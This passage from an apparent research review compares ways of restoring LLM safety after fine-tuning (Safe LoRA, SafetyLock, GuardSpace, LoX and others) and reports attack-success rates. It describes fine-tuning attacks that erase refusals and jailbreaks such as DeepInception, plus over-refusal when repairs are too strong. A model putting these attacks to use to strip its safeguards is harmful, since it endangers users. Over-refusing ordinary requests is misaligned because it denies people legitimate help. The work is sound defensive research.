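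Later tests of RESTA were less favourable. In *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) fully fine-tuned a 1.1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics, which raised its score from 1.3% to 15.1%. RESTA then lowered the score to 2.9%, removing most of the gain. Zhou and colleagues also saw large losses in the LSSF trial, but they added the vector at twice the original weight.

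RESTA has no subspace beyond the single direction of δ.

### Projecting onto a difference in weights

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, needed neither safety data nor an unsafe copy. They start from the difference between the aligned and base weights, which developers of open models usually publish:

D = W(aligned) − W(base)

The textbook projection onto the columns of D is

P = D(DᵀD)⁻¹Dᵀ

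Safe LoRA compares each LoRA update ΔW with its projected version, treating both matrices as long lists of numbers:

similarity = ⟨ΔW, PΔW⟩ / (‖ΔW‖ ‖PΔW‖)

If the similarity is below a threshold τ, PΔW replaces ΔW. Otherwise the update stays as it is. Hsu and colleagues reason that updates far from D weaken safety.

This formula has a problem when D is square, as Hsu and colleagues assume. The inverse exists only if D is invertible, and in that case

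P = D D⁻¹ (Dᵀ)⁻¹ Dᵀ = I

If D is invertible, the projection keeps every direction and changes nothing. D probably is invertible, or close to it, because full training usually changes a weight matrix at least slightly in every direction. But Hsu and colleagues report that this version restored safety, so either D was missing some directions in their models or rounding errors in the inverse affected the result.

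Their main results use a faster substitute:

C = DDᵀ / ‖D‖

In terms of the singular values σᵢ and left singular vectors uᵢ of D, this is

C = (σ₁²/‖D‖) u₁u₁ᵀ + (σ₂²/‖D‖) u₂u₂ᵀ + …

C is not a projection either, because it rescales each direction by a different factor. If D has singular values of 0.3 and 0.1, then ‖D‖ is 0.316, and C turns an update of (1, 1) along the corresponding directions into (0.28, 0.03). If D were ten times smaller, the similarity would not change, so Safe LoRA would select the same layers, but C would shrink the update to (0.028, 0.003).

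For a square matrix, the average of these factors equals the root-mean-square entry of D. Weights in models of this size are typically a few hundredths, and *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* reports that alignment changes the weights of Llama 3.1 8B by about 4.5% of their norm. Together, these figures suggest an average factor of around 0.001. Multiplying an update by C therefore nearly deletes it, unless the update lies mostly along the largest directions of D.

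The results fit this reading. In the table, the first number is utility, measured as a score out of 10 on MT-Bench (a test of open-ended answers) or, for summaries, as the percentage overlap with a reference text. The second is the attack success rate, where any answer without a refusal phrase counts as a success.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Aligned model | After LoRA | After Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
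| Llama 2 7B, 100 harmful examples | 6.31 / 3.0% | 4.54 / 95.8% | 6.34 / 3.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, 100 harmful examples | 5.18 / 7.3% | 5.85 / 94.9% | 5.05 / 6.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 6.31 / 3.0% | 5.06 / 86.7% | 5.62 / 6.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, summaries and 100 harmful examples | 34.0 / 3.0% | 50.7 / 45.5% | 49.8 / 8.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, summaries and 100 harmful examples | 28.7 / 6.4% | 49.4 / 20.6% | 49.0 / 10.3% |
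| Llama 2 7B, summaries only | 34.0 / 3.0% | 49.6 / 9.7% | 51.0 / 3.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, summaries only | 28.7 / 6.4% | 49.0 / 7.3% | 47.6 / 7.0% |

(Hsu and colleagues give two attack success rates for the aligned Llama 3.)

For the models trained only on harmful examples, Hsu and colleagues applied C to every LoRA update. Both models returned almost exactly to their original levels of utility and safety. Discarding the fine-tuning would have produced the same pattern, so the result doesn't show that D contains a safety subspace, even though discarding the fine-tuning is sensible when the whole dataset is harmful.

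The summary trials are more informative, because the repaired models kept most of what they had learned. For Llama 2, Hsu and colleagues changed only about 11% of the updates, so low similarity may be a good way to find the updates that do the most damage. They did not report setting the same updates to zero or deleting an equal number at random, either of which could help show whether C contributes anything further.

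The choice of reference model also made little difference. Hsu and colleagues got very similar results when they replaced the base model with a copy of the aligned model trained on harmful data. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which presents a later repair method, reports that most projected updates for Qwen 2 were identical whether the reference pair included the base model or a version trained on 500 safety examples. These findings are easier to explain if the main effect is to remove selected updates than if the exact directions of D matter a great deal.

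DirectionAlign, which explicitly resets part of the fine-tuned weights to their aligned values, also works fairly well. Zhang and colleagues tested it on a Llama 2 model trained to write database queries. Attack success fell from 15.4% to 2.1%, and the query score fell from 99.4 to 96.8. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that Safe LoRA usually made Llama models safer but less accurate, with mixed results for Qwen.

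### Choosing weights one by one

Yi and colleagues' subspace-oriented model fusion also starts from the difference between the fine-tuned and aligned models' weights. It multiplies each entry of the difference by a number between 0 and 1, where 0 restores the aligned value and 1 keeps the fine-tuned one, and adds the result to the aligned weights. Yi and colleagues train these numbers on pairs of safe and unsafe answers so that the combined model prefers the safe ones.

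When every number is exactly 0 or 1, this is a mathematical projection, since applying it twice has the same effect as applying it once. But it selects individual weights, so there is no reason to expect it to be low-dimensional, and it has little in common with directions in activations.

GPT-3.5 compared each model's answers with those of the original base model. On one set of harmful questions, the average preference score of the LoRA models rose from 37.2 to 77.1, slightly above the aligned model's 76.2. On another it rose from 8.4 to 33.7, below the aligned model's 52.8. Task scores fell by at most 1.1 points. With either version of the method, the fully fine-tuned models scored above 43 on the first set, compared with 33.8 for the aligned model. Choosing the weights is itself a form of safety training, so it can teach the model something new as well as restore what it lost.

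### Repair with a single refusal

Zhang and colleagues train the fine-tuned model again on a single refusal, without searching for safety weights. They collected 256 harmful instructions, had Llama 2 write refusals to them, and searched for the example that would best train the model to answer harmful prompts like the aligned model and task prompts like the fine-tuned one. The chosen example is a refusal to explain how to bypass system security checks. They then trained each damaged model on it for ten passes.

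| Model | Attack success, aligned | After 100 harmful examples | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples, so the GPT-4.1 repair used ten. After repair, Mistral and Qwen still answered some harmful requests, but fewer than they had before the harmful fine-tuning. In the open models, accuracy on mathematics, database queries and summaries fell by 0.3 points or less. The repair also worked when the harmful data had included the question used for the repair, paired with a harmful answer.

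A general refusal worked better than a specific one. Harmful training had raised attack success in Llama 2 to 95.2%. Refusing a vague request such as "How can I cause damage?" lowered it to 0.3% or less, while a refusal to write malware lowered it to 16.4% and a refusal to give personal financial advice lowered it to 15.2%.

To explain why so little data is enough, Zhang and colleagues apply SVD to the safety gradient, the weight change that the refusal calls for. In a typical matrix of Llama 3.1, the 20 largest directions had 92% of the gradient's energy. They also repaired models directly, without further training, by keeping only the first k terms:

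W(repaired) = W(fine-tuned) − αη(σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σₖuₖvₖᵀ)

Here η is the learning rate and α sets the strength. They report that k = 20 is enough to restore safety, although they emphasise k = 50 in the appendix. Attack success was relatively high when α was small and fell sharply when α was above 0.8, but above 1.2 the model began refusing ordinary requests.

The low rank is weaker evidence for a safety subspace than it appears. A gradient is a sum of one rank-one term per token, so its rank can't exceed the number of tokens in the example. The chosen question and answer total 16 words, and an ordinary example of the same length would also have a low-rank gradient. The reported energy is still slightly below 100% at 100 directions, so the calculation may have included more text or some rounding error. Zhang and colleagues compare gradients between models but don't report the same figures for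 ordinary examples.

They also find that the gradient of one refusal overlaps strongly with the average gradient of the whole safety set, scoring between 0.75 and 0.94 on φ, the overlap measure that Wei and colleagues used. This score rises with the number of directions included. If the average gradient covered every direction, any example would score 1, including the pancake recipe. The finding is compatible with a shared refusal subspace, but it needs an ordinary example as a baseline.

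One-example repair is therefore ordinary fine-tuning, and the subspace is a proposed explanation for why it works. Even the direct edit uses directions in weight changes, not in activations.

*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on the claim that the repair doesn't harm a model's other abilities. When the repair was applied to models fine-tuned on 12 other datasets, average accuracy fell from 69.3% to 54.0% in Llama 3 and from 73.0% to 66.6% in Qwen 2. Llama's accuracy stayed at 87.2% on BoolQ but fell from 86.6% to 18.8% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Most of those questions offer four options, so the score was worse than guessing, and the model had probably stopped giving valid answers. Aliev and colleagues were promoting a competing method and may not have tuned this one as carefully, but the pattern resembles the excessive refusal that Zhang and colleagues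 themselves saw at high strengths.

### Steering attention heads

SafetyLock is closer to the activation-based methods. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety*, fed an aligned model pairs of safe and unsafe responses and trained a simple classifier on the activations of each attention head. They kept the heads with the most accurate classifiers (24 in Llama 3 8B). For each of these heads, they computed the average activation on safe responses minus the average on unsafe ones.

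The repair adds a multiple of these differences to the same heads of the fine-tuned model as it generates text. Because the added vectors are the same for every prompt, one can also add them permanently to the model's bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its output). Computing the directions took 2 to 10 minutes, and transferring them to a fine-tuned model took less than a hundredth of a second.

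In the main result, constant steering reduced attack success from 54.24% to 0.03%. Under DeepInception, a jailbreak that hides the request inside layers of fiction, attack success fell from 98% to 2%. In a test of normal use, the share of prompts the model answered fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%.

SafetyLock uses only one activation direction per head and adds a fixed vector instead of projecting. Its success suggests that a repair can use recorded activations without SVD.

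It also depends on the aligned model's directions still working after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues support this by showing that the original and fine-tuned models' activations had almost identical distributions in the most effective head. However, they recorded these activations while the models processed prewritten responses. One of their pairs contrasts "Jay Z is an idiot!" with a polite refusal to give an opinion. A head may well distinguish these two sentences even in a model that would write the insult. Wei and colleagues' head-removal experiment suggests that refusals needn't depend on the heads with the most accurate classifiers.

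Selecting heads by the effect of removing them avoids this difficulty. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (2024) reports that removing a single head from Llama 2 7B Chat made it answer 16 times as many harmful requests. Models fine-tuned from the same base also had overlapping sets of important heads. This overlap better supports transferring a correction between them, although the same heads could still use different directions.

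### Generating a filter for each model

HyperSafe (Aliev and colleagues, July 2026) leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged and adds a separate small neural network. This network reads the model's activations on each prompt and estimates whether the prompt is harmful. If the estimate exceeds 0.5, the system returns a refusal. Otherwise the model answers as usual.

Training a new side network for every fine-tuned model would be expensive, so another network generates its weights:

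1. Aliev and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on 18 datasets and trained a side network for each result, using about 7,000 examples from BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers with safety labels.
2. They trained the generator to predict a side network's weights from the fine-tuned model's average activations at each layer.
3. For a new model, they record activations on 50 prompts from its task and run the generator once, which takes less than a minute.

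They tested the filter on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B, using 12 datasets that the generator had not seen. Fine-tuning had raised the average share of harmful answers to between 19% and 31%, depending on the model and the test. With the filter, the share was below 1% for every dataset. Average accuracy fell from 69.3% to 68.5% in Llama and from 73.0% to 72.8% in Qwen, though Llama lost about 3.5 points on each of two datasets.

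HyperSafe feeds activations to a classifier with several layers rather than using a subspace. The classifier acts as a filter and doesn't restore the model's own refusals, so anyone with the weights can run the model without it. This makes HyperSafe more useful to a company that hosts fine-tuned models than to one that releases them.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from tailoring the filter to each model. Side networks generated for LoRA models worked equally well on fully fine-tuned versions, where they reduced harmful answers from an average of 14.6% to 0.1%. Aliev and colleagues present this as a sign of generality, but it could also mean that one fixed side network per base model would be enough. They compare HyperSafe with Llama Guard 4, a general-purpose filter that missed 6.5% of AdvBench, but not with a fixed side network.

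One of their ablations shows why low harmfulness alone is a poor measure of a filter. When they left out the part of training that teaches the generator to let safe prompts through, harmful answers fell to 0.0%, but average accuracy on four tasks dropped from 61.6% to 48.9%. As with LSSF, the accuracy tests don't focus on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### Costs and requirements

The table includes LSSF for comparison. The losses are those in each method's original trial unless the table names another.

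| Method | Models and data needed | Training | What it changes | Run-time cost | Reported loss of utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESTA | aligned model, unsafe copy, 100 harmful examples | one short run for the unsafe copy | all fine-tuned weights | none | under 1 point on average; 12 points on mathematics in Yi and colleagues' test |
| Safe LoRA | aligned and base weights | none | selected LoRA updates | none | up to 1.4 points on summaries |
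| Subspace-oriented fusion | aligned model, pairs of safe and unsafe answers | one run to choose the weights | individual weights | none | up to 1.1 points |
| One-example repair | one refusal, chosen with the help of the aligned model | ten passes over it | weights | none | up to 0.3 points; 6 to 15 on average in Aliev and colleagues' test |
| SafetyLock | aligned model, pairs of safe and unsafe responses | a small classifier per head | activations of selected heads, or biases | negligible | 1.3 points fewer prompts answered |
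| HyperSafe | 18 fine-tuned models and safety data in advance, then 50 task prompts | extensive, once per base model | nothing in the model | a side network with 3–4% as many parameters | 0.2 to 0.8 points on average |
| LSSF | aligned model, unsafe copy, harmful examples, 128 refusals | one short run for the unsafe copy | all fine-tuned weights | none | up to 2 points |

LSSF needs more preparation than RESTA or Safe LoRA, and its reported results are not clearly better than those of one-example repair. The original trials of these six methods don't include LSSF, and Zhou and colleagues compared it with only one of them, RESTA. A direct comparison with one-example repair would be especially useful, because that method needs so little data and its effect on utility is disputed.

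The published safety figures can't be compared directly because the studies measure different things. Bhardwaj and colleagues had GPT-4 label answers as harmful and dropped the cases it declined to judge. Yi and colleagues compared each model's answers with the base model's, so their scores depend on how unsafe the base model was. Hsu and colleagues used a keyword test, which gave an attack success rate of 86.7% for Llama 2 fine-tuned on Alpaca, but GPT-4 gave the same model an average harmfulness of only 2.25 out of 5. Many of the answers counted as successful attacks were therefore probably mild or harmless.

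Two studies, by Zhang and colleagues and by Aliev and colleagues, used the HEx-PHI requests to test one-example repair on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, but their results differed. Attack success was 0.0% after nearly all of Zhang and colleagues' repairs, while Aliev and colleagues found rates from 0.7% to 9.3%. The studies used different fine-tuning data, slightly different versions of the model and different automatic judges, any of which could explain the gap.

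## Studies that follow or constrain safety directions during fine-tuning

Zhou and colleagues inferred from LSSF's success that the safety subspace stays largely unchanged during fine-tuning. Other researchers have tracked related directions through training and found that they move considerably, but these researchers did not recompute LSSF's own subspace. A recorded direction may still be useful after such movement, because later layers may respond to the old direction almost as well as to the new one.

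A second group of studies prevents fine-tuning from changing certain directions or weights. If refusals then survive, they probably depend on those directions or weights, though a constraint can also help just by reducing how much fine-tuning changes the model overall.

### How far the refusal direction turns

In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2 7B with LoRA for ten passes over 6,659 reasoning problems and 10,000 Alpaca examples. At several points they recomputed the difference of means in every layer and measured its cosine similarity to the original refusal direction.

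The direction turned in all three models, most sharply during the first pass. In the Llama models, it turned more in the later layers. In Qwen, it turned most in the middle layers, but also strongly in the late ones. Du and colleagues suggest that this drift is one reason the models refuse less after fine-tuning.

The cosine compares only the directions, not how far apart the two averages are. Suppose harmful prompts average (4, 0) and harmless ones (0, 0), which gives a refusal direction of (1, 0). If fine-tuning moves the harmful average to (1, 0), the separation shrinks by three quarters but the cosine is still 1. If it moves to (4, 3) instead, the cosine falls to 0.8, even though the harmful average is still 4 units along the old direction.

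Part of any measured change in a safety direction's angle is sampling noise, because directions computed from two different sets of prompts differ somewhat even in the same model. That difference would be a useful baseline.

### Penalising movement along the old direction

To test whether drift matters, Du and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective. Their method, ProCon, records how far each response token's activation x lies along the original refusal direction r before training:

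z = rᵀx

During training it penalises any departure from that value, summed over all layers and response tokens:

total loss = task loss + α Σ |z_now − z_before|

The penalty does not directly limit the angle. In the example above, moving the harmful average from (4, 0) to (4, 3) turns the direction by 37 degrees without changing z. The penalty also applies only to the training data, so when that data is harmless, it does not directly limit how activations change for harmful requests. It still reduced the measured drift, especially in the later layers.

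Du and colleagues added a warm-up phase with a strong penalty, followed by ten passes with no penalty. They also mixed 1,000 safety examples into the data. In each cell below, the first number is the attack success rate, averaged over two sets of direct requests and four kinds of jailbreak, and the second is accuracy on the reasoning task.

| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
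| Aligned model | 6.1% / 41.6% | 5.7% / 73.6% | 18.9% / 63.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% / 66.0% | 71.3% / 76.6% | 69.1% / 75.0% |
| Light penalty throughout | 28.8% / 66.2% | 62.7% / 76.4% | 36.3% / 74.8% |
| Strong penalty in warm-up only | 20.5% / 66.4% | 37.9% / 77.0% | 33.5% / 75.6% |
| Warm-up and safety examples | 12.9% / 67.0% | 9.2% / 76.2% | 17.6% / 76.0% |

The penalty clearly helped, with almost no loss of accuracy. For comparison, Safe LoRA and RESTA, two repairs applied to Llama 2 after ordinary fine-tuning, left attack success at 42.6% and 49.0%. The penalty was less effective when Du and colleagues added 100 harmful examples to Llama 2's training set. Attack success was then 67.1% without a penalty, 56.0% with the light penalty and 39.8% with the warm-up.

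It is harder to say how much of the best result is due to the refusal direction. In Llama 2, safety examples alone lowered attack success to 35.3%, so the penalty contributed a good deal beyond them. The table of results for the other two models has no such row. In Llama 3, most of the last improvement came when the safety examples were added, and a competing method that also used them reached 11.0% without any reference to the refusal direction. (That method, SWAT, shifts more of the learning into parts of the model whose changes do little damage to safety.)

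Keeping a light penalty after ProCon's warm-up made no consistent difference. This is a little puzzling, because if ProCon worked by holding activations in place, one would expect the drift to resume during the ten passes without a penalty. Du and colleagues point out that the loss is highest at the start of training, which causes large weight changes. A strong penalty in this phase may lead the model to a solution from which later training needs only small changes, and other constraints might have the same effect. Their experiments vary the strength of the penalty, its duration and the layers it covers, but not the direction. Penalising movement along a random direction instead of r, scaled to restrain training equally, would show whether the choice of direction matters.

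### A guard model that stopped refusing

Hossain and colleagues followed a subspace of 32 directions through the fine-tuning of three guard models. They trained each model for three passes over 2,000 ordinary Alpaca examples. To measure drift, they projected the change in activations onto the original subspace U and averaged its length over their calibration prompts:

drift = average of ‖Uᵀ(h_after − h_before)‖

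The most striking result is for IBM's Granite Guardian, whose refusal rate fell from 85% to 0% after ordinary fine-tuning but only to 75% when fine-tuning included a penalty on drift. Each rate was measured on 20 harmful prompts, so the counts were 17, 0 and 15 refusals. The fall to 0% is far too large to be chance, but with so few prompts, a measured rate of 75% is compatible with a true rate from about 51% to 91%.

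The collapse also seems to have affected much more than safety. The fine-tuned model neither refused nor complied with any of the 20 requests, and Hossain and colleagues describe such output as off-topic and incoherent. The distance between its average activations on harmful and harmless prompts fell from 12.19 to 0.00, so the activations no longer separated the two groups. This is surprising for LoRA training with only about 190 weight updates at a modest learning rate, so a numerical fault in the run would be worth ruling out before attributing the collapse to the fragility of safety directions.

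Counting refusals by keyword is also an odd way to test a guard model such as Llama Guard, which classifies requests and normally answers with a label. By this measure, fine-tuning made Llama Guard safer, because it "refused" one of the 20 prompts before fine-tuning and three afterwards.

In all three models, a large part of the change in activations lay inside the subspace. The ratio of the change's length inside the subspace to its total length was 0.77 in Granite, 0.65 in WildGuard and 0.51 in Llama Guard. WildGuard and Llama Guard have 4,096-dimensional activations, for which a random 32-dimensional subspace would give a ratio of about 0.09. Hossain and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning disproportionately overwrites the directions most important for safety. But they measured the change on the same prompts that define the subspace, and most of the subspace's directions reflect ordinary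 differences between those prompts. A subspace both built from and measured on cooking questions might well give a similar ratio.

WildGuard is the more informative case for realignment. It drifted least of the three, and the separation between harmful and harmless prompts, relative to the spread within each group, rose slightly from 0.97 to 1.01. Yet its refusals fell from seven to one, and its attack success rate on a larger set of benchmarks rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. Hossain and colleagues attribute the failure to the processing that turns the subspace into a decision. If they are right, restoring the activations along these directions would do little, because the model had not lost them.

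Their penalty is a weighted version of the drift measure:

penalty = average of ‖F ⊙ Uᵀ(h_now − h_before)‖²

Here ⊙ multiplies each direction's change by that direction's weight. The weights F are the average squared activations along each direction, rescaled to average 1, so the penalty most strongly protects the directions with the largest activations. Hossain and colleagues call the weights an approximation to Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a model's output is to a change, but the formula doesn't measure sensitivity. The whole penalty gets stronger when its gradient conflicts with the task's gradient.

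In WildGuard, the penalty lowered attack success to 3.6%, compared with 9.2% for the original model. Holding activations near their original values doesn't obviously explain this improvement. Hossain and colleagues say the penalty sharpened the boundary between the classes. Their tables don't include performance on a user's task or the share of harmless prompts that the guard wrongly flagged, so the improvement could also come from the guard flagging more requests of every kind.

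### Freezing the most important weights

An apparently simpler form of protection is to exclude safety-critical weights from training. Wei and colleagues ranked the individual weights of Llama 2 7B Chat by their importance for refusals, froze the highest-ranked ones, and trained the rest on ordinary Alpaca examples. They then measured attack success:

| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
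|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped when the training set had only ten examples. With 100 examples, freezing two thirds of the weights barely slowed the loss of refusals. Wei and colleagues connect this to an earlier hypothesis by Lee and colleagues that fine-tuning creates alternative pathways around the original safety mechanism.

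The result doesn't require a new pathway, however. Take a single output that depends on two inputs:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose the weights are 3 and 1, and a harmful request produces the inputs (1, 1), so that y = 3 + 1 = 4. If we freeze the first weight because it contributes most, training can still change the second from 1 to −3, which makes y zero. The signal disappears even though the most important weight is unchanged and the request takes the same route through the model.

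In this experiment, Wei and colleagues froze individual weights rather than the subspaces they had found with ActSVD, because the way those subspaces are constructed makes them hard to freeze. The failure is therefore little evidence about whether protecting a subspace would work.

### Blocking changes that harmful prompts would trigger

In the two-weight example, a better rule is to forbid any weight change that alters the output for the harmful request, whose inputs are (1, 1). The first weight can then fall by any amount as long as the second rises by the same amount. The model can still learn, because changing the weights from (3, 1) to (2, 2) keeps y at 4 for the harmful request but changes the output for a task input of (1, 0) from 3 to 2.

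GuardSpace, a method by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, applies this rule to every weight matrix that LoRA changes. It records the matrix's inputs X on harmful prompts and computes

C = XXᵀ

The eigenvectors of C with an eigenvalue of zero are the input directions that harmful prompts never use. They span the null space, and the method builds a projection P onto it. The LoRA correction BA becomes BAP. Since PX = 0, the correction has no effect on the recorded inputs:

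(W + BAP)X = WX

ActSVD multiplies the weight matrix W from the left, which selects output directions, whereas GuardSpace multiplies the correction from the right, which restricts the inputs the correction acts on.

The guarantee carries through the whole model:

1. In the first layer, the recorded prompts have the same inputs as before fine-tuning, so the outputs are also the same.
2. The next layer therefore receives unchanged inputs, and the same argument applies to it and to every layer after it.
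3. The activation at the end of each recorded prompt is unchanged, and so are the probabilities of the first word of the answer.

The guarantee holds exactly only for the first word of the response, because after that the model also processes response tokens that are not in X. This may be enough for refusals, where the first few words matter most.

A strict null space is probably empty in practice. Zhang and colleagues use 520 prompts to build P, and Llama 2 7B's activations have 4,096 entries in most places. Even at eight tokens per prompt, there are 4,160 recorded vectors, which would normally extend at least slightly in every direction. The method presumably treats very small eigenvalues as zero, which would make the protection approximate even for the recorded prompts.

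GuardSpace also changes how LoRA starts. Zhang and colleagues apply SVD to WC, which emphasises the parts of W that respond strongly to harmful prompts. They then undo the multiplication by C, so that the components add up to W again:

W = (σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …)C⁻¹

They freeze the components with the largest singular values, as relevant to safety, and let training start from the 128 smallest. An ablation on Llama 2 7B Chat separates the two parts. The training data were mathematics problems, with harmful examples making up 10% of the set, and the harmful score is the share of answers that a classifier judged unsafe:

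| | Harmful score | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 2.4% | 13.8% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% |
| Split of the weights only | 52.0% | 28.6% |
| Null-space projection only | 5.2% | 26.2% |
| Both | 3.6% | 28.0% |

Nearly all the protection comes from the null-space projection. The split, the part that resembles a safety subspace, lowered the harmful score by only four points on its own. That agrees with Wei and colleagues' result, since the trained part can still cancel a frozen component's effect.

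The full method also worked in other models and on other tasks. On the same mathematics data, it reduced the harmful score from 30.0% to 3.2% in Qwen 2 7B and from 50.0% to 2.8% in Gemma 2 9B, while accuracy stayed within about a point of ordinary LoRA's. With purely harmless data, ordinary LoRA raised Llama 2's harmful score only to 8.8%, and GuardSpace kept it at 2.8%.

Building the projection from more harmful prompts helped up to a point. The harmful score was 24.8% with 120 prompts and between 4% and 6% with more than 220. The type of prompt mattered less. Prompts from AdvBench worked well, but the lowest harmful scores came from RealToxicityPrompts, which contains sentence openings from web text rather than requests that a model should refuse. This suggests that the projection protects the model's processing of a broad range of text. Testing a projection built from ordinary instructions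 would show whether the prompts need to be harmful.

### Protecting outputs instead of inputs

SaLoRA, an earlier method, works on the output side. Zhang and colleagues describe it as projecting the features that LoRA adds into a subspace orthogonal to the original safety features. If the columns of U are the safety directions, the correction becomes

(I − UUᵀ)BA

It can then no longer change the model's outputs along those directions. This comes closer than GuardSpace to protecting the kind of subspace LSSF uses.

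Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) tested SaLoRA while evaluating their own method in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*. In all six comparisons, attack success was higher with SaLoRA than with ordinary LoRA, by 0.7 to 10.8 percentage points. For Llama 2 7B Chat trained on mathematics, for example, it was 30.8% with SaLoRA and 25.9% with ordinary LoRA. They used a safety subspace of 32 directions per matrix, and other settings might have worked better. The comparisons don't isolate the effect of the projection, because SaLoRA also starts from a different initial correction.

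Such a failure may occur because the correction can still change the output on a harmful request in the other 4,064 dimensions, which later layers combine with the 32 protected ones. Activations along the protected directions may also change, because earlier layers can pass on different inputs. GuardSpace avoids both problems on its recorded prompts by leaving the whole output unchanged.

Two other methods, SafeGrad and safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), act on each training step. As Kim and colleagues summarise them, they filter out the parts of the task's gradient that conflict with safety. In the simplest version of this idea, g is the step that the task calls for and s is a step that would improve safety. If the two conflict, so that gᵀs is negative, the conflicting part comes out:

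g′ = g − (gᵀs / ‖s‖²) s

With g = (3, −1) and s = (0, 1), the new step is (3, 0), which keeps the progress on the task and no longer moves against safety. This protection holds only for small steps, because the effect of a larger step depends on how the safety gradient changes along the way. However, one can recompute s during training, whereas a subspace recorded in the aligned model stays fixed as the model changes.

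### Changing coordinates before freezing

Kim and colleagues' own method, WSR-Tune, freezes weights after rewriting them in different coordinates. They record a layer's inputs H on harmful prompts with refusals, compute the eigenvectors U of HHᵀ, and rewrite the weights as

W̃ = WU

Each entry of W̃ gives one output's response to one of these input directions. Kim and colleagues rank the entries by how strongly the loss on the safety examples depends on them, freeze the top 10% and train the rest.

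In the two-weight example, the harmful input (1, 1) becomes the first coordinate and (1, −1) the second. Freezing the first coefficient keeps the output for the harmful request constant, whatever happens to the second. In the original coordinates, freezing either weight alone would not do this. Real prompts use many directions, and WSR-Tune freezes only some of them for each output, so its protection is partial.

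They trained Llama 2 7B Chat on mathematics and measured attack success on direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak:

| Full fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B Chat | Average attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 20.8% | 41.2% |
| Freezing in the original coordinates | 9.2% | 40.4% |
| Freezing in the new coordinates | 6.9% | 39.0% |

All these models still refused nearly every direct request, so the averages mostly reflect how well they resisted jailbreaks. WSR-Tune also reduced attack success in the larger Llama 2 13B, from 10.0% to 1.4%, while accuracy rose from 45.9% to 49.6%.

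The new coordinates made less difference than the freezing itself in this ablation. The remaining gap of 2.3 points may be partly noise. When Kim and colleagues rotated the output coordinates at random, which should add no information about safety, attack success was 8.2%. The new coordinates had a larger advantage in a Llama 2 7B model with its own safety training. Attack success there was 53.8% with no freezing, and freezing 10% of the weights reduced it to 34.0% in the original coordinates and 14.7% in the new ones.

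Freezing 1% of the coefficients in the chat model worked as well as freezing 10%, with attack success of 6.8% and 6.9% respectively. Part of the effect may therefore come from the change of coordinates rather than the freezing. The optimiser, AdamW, adjusts the step size for each coordinate separately, so changing coordinates alters training even when nothing is frozen. Kim and colleagues report freezing between 1% and 50%. A run in the new coordinates with 0% frozen would measure the effect of the change alone.

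They did measure how selective the protection is, using 256 safety examples and 256 mathematics examples that had played no part in choosing the coordinates or the frozen entries. The frozen coefficients covered 53% of the activation energy on the safety examples and 36% on the mathematics examples. In the original coordinates the figures were 32% and 29%. The change of coordinates made the protection more selective, but a good deal of what it froze also responded to the user's task. (The next section covers this overlap between safety and useful abilities.)

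It is unclear why freezing in the original coordinates worked so much better here than in Wei and colleagues' experiment. Training on mathematics problems may weaken refusals less than training on Alpaca's general instructions, and the two groups used different safety tests. SN-Tune, which freezes selected safety neurons, did badly even in Kim and colleagues' trials, where attack success in Llama 3.1 8B was 54.4%, compared with 9.3% for unprotected fine-tuning.

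### Strengthening alignment beforehand

Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, leave fine-tuning unconstrained and change the aligned model before it begins. This suits a developer who releases the weights and has no control over what users do with them. The subspace here lies in weight changes, not in activations. They apply SVD to D, the difference between aligned and base weights that Safe LoRA also uses, and find its k leading output directions, Uₖ. They then push the weights further along them:

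W(LoX) = W(aligned) + α UₖUₖᵀD

They choose k as the smallest number of directions that makes the base model about as safe as the aligned one. Six directions per matrix were enough for their main model, a Llama 2 7B they had aligned themselves. With α = 1.25, the change along those six is 2.25 times its original size.

Perin and colleagues fine-tuned models with and without this preparation. The table gives attack success afterwards for the version of Llama 2 with the most alignment data (65,600 examples) and for a version with 22,500:

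| Fine-tuning data | 65,600: without → with LoX | 22,500: without → with LoX |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 11% → 0% | 47% → 13% |
| Alpaca | 32% → 9% | 69% → 56% |
| Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions | 52% → 7% | – |
| Harmful examples | 63% → 9% | – |
| Examples that teach the model to obey everything | 84% → 42% | 69% → 81% |

Mathematics accuracy fell by one percentage point or less. The benefit was less consistent in the model with less alignment data, where LoX made the last attack more successful. In Mistral 7B, LoX lowered the success of the Alpaca attack by only three points. Stronger training also reduced the protection. When trained on mathematics at the higher of two learning rates, the model with LoX was no safer than the model without it after the first and sixth passes, and less safe after the second.

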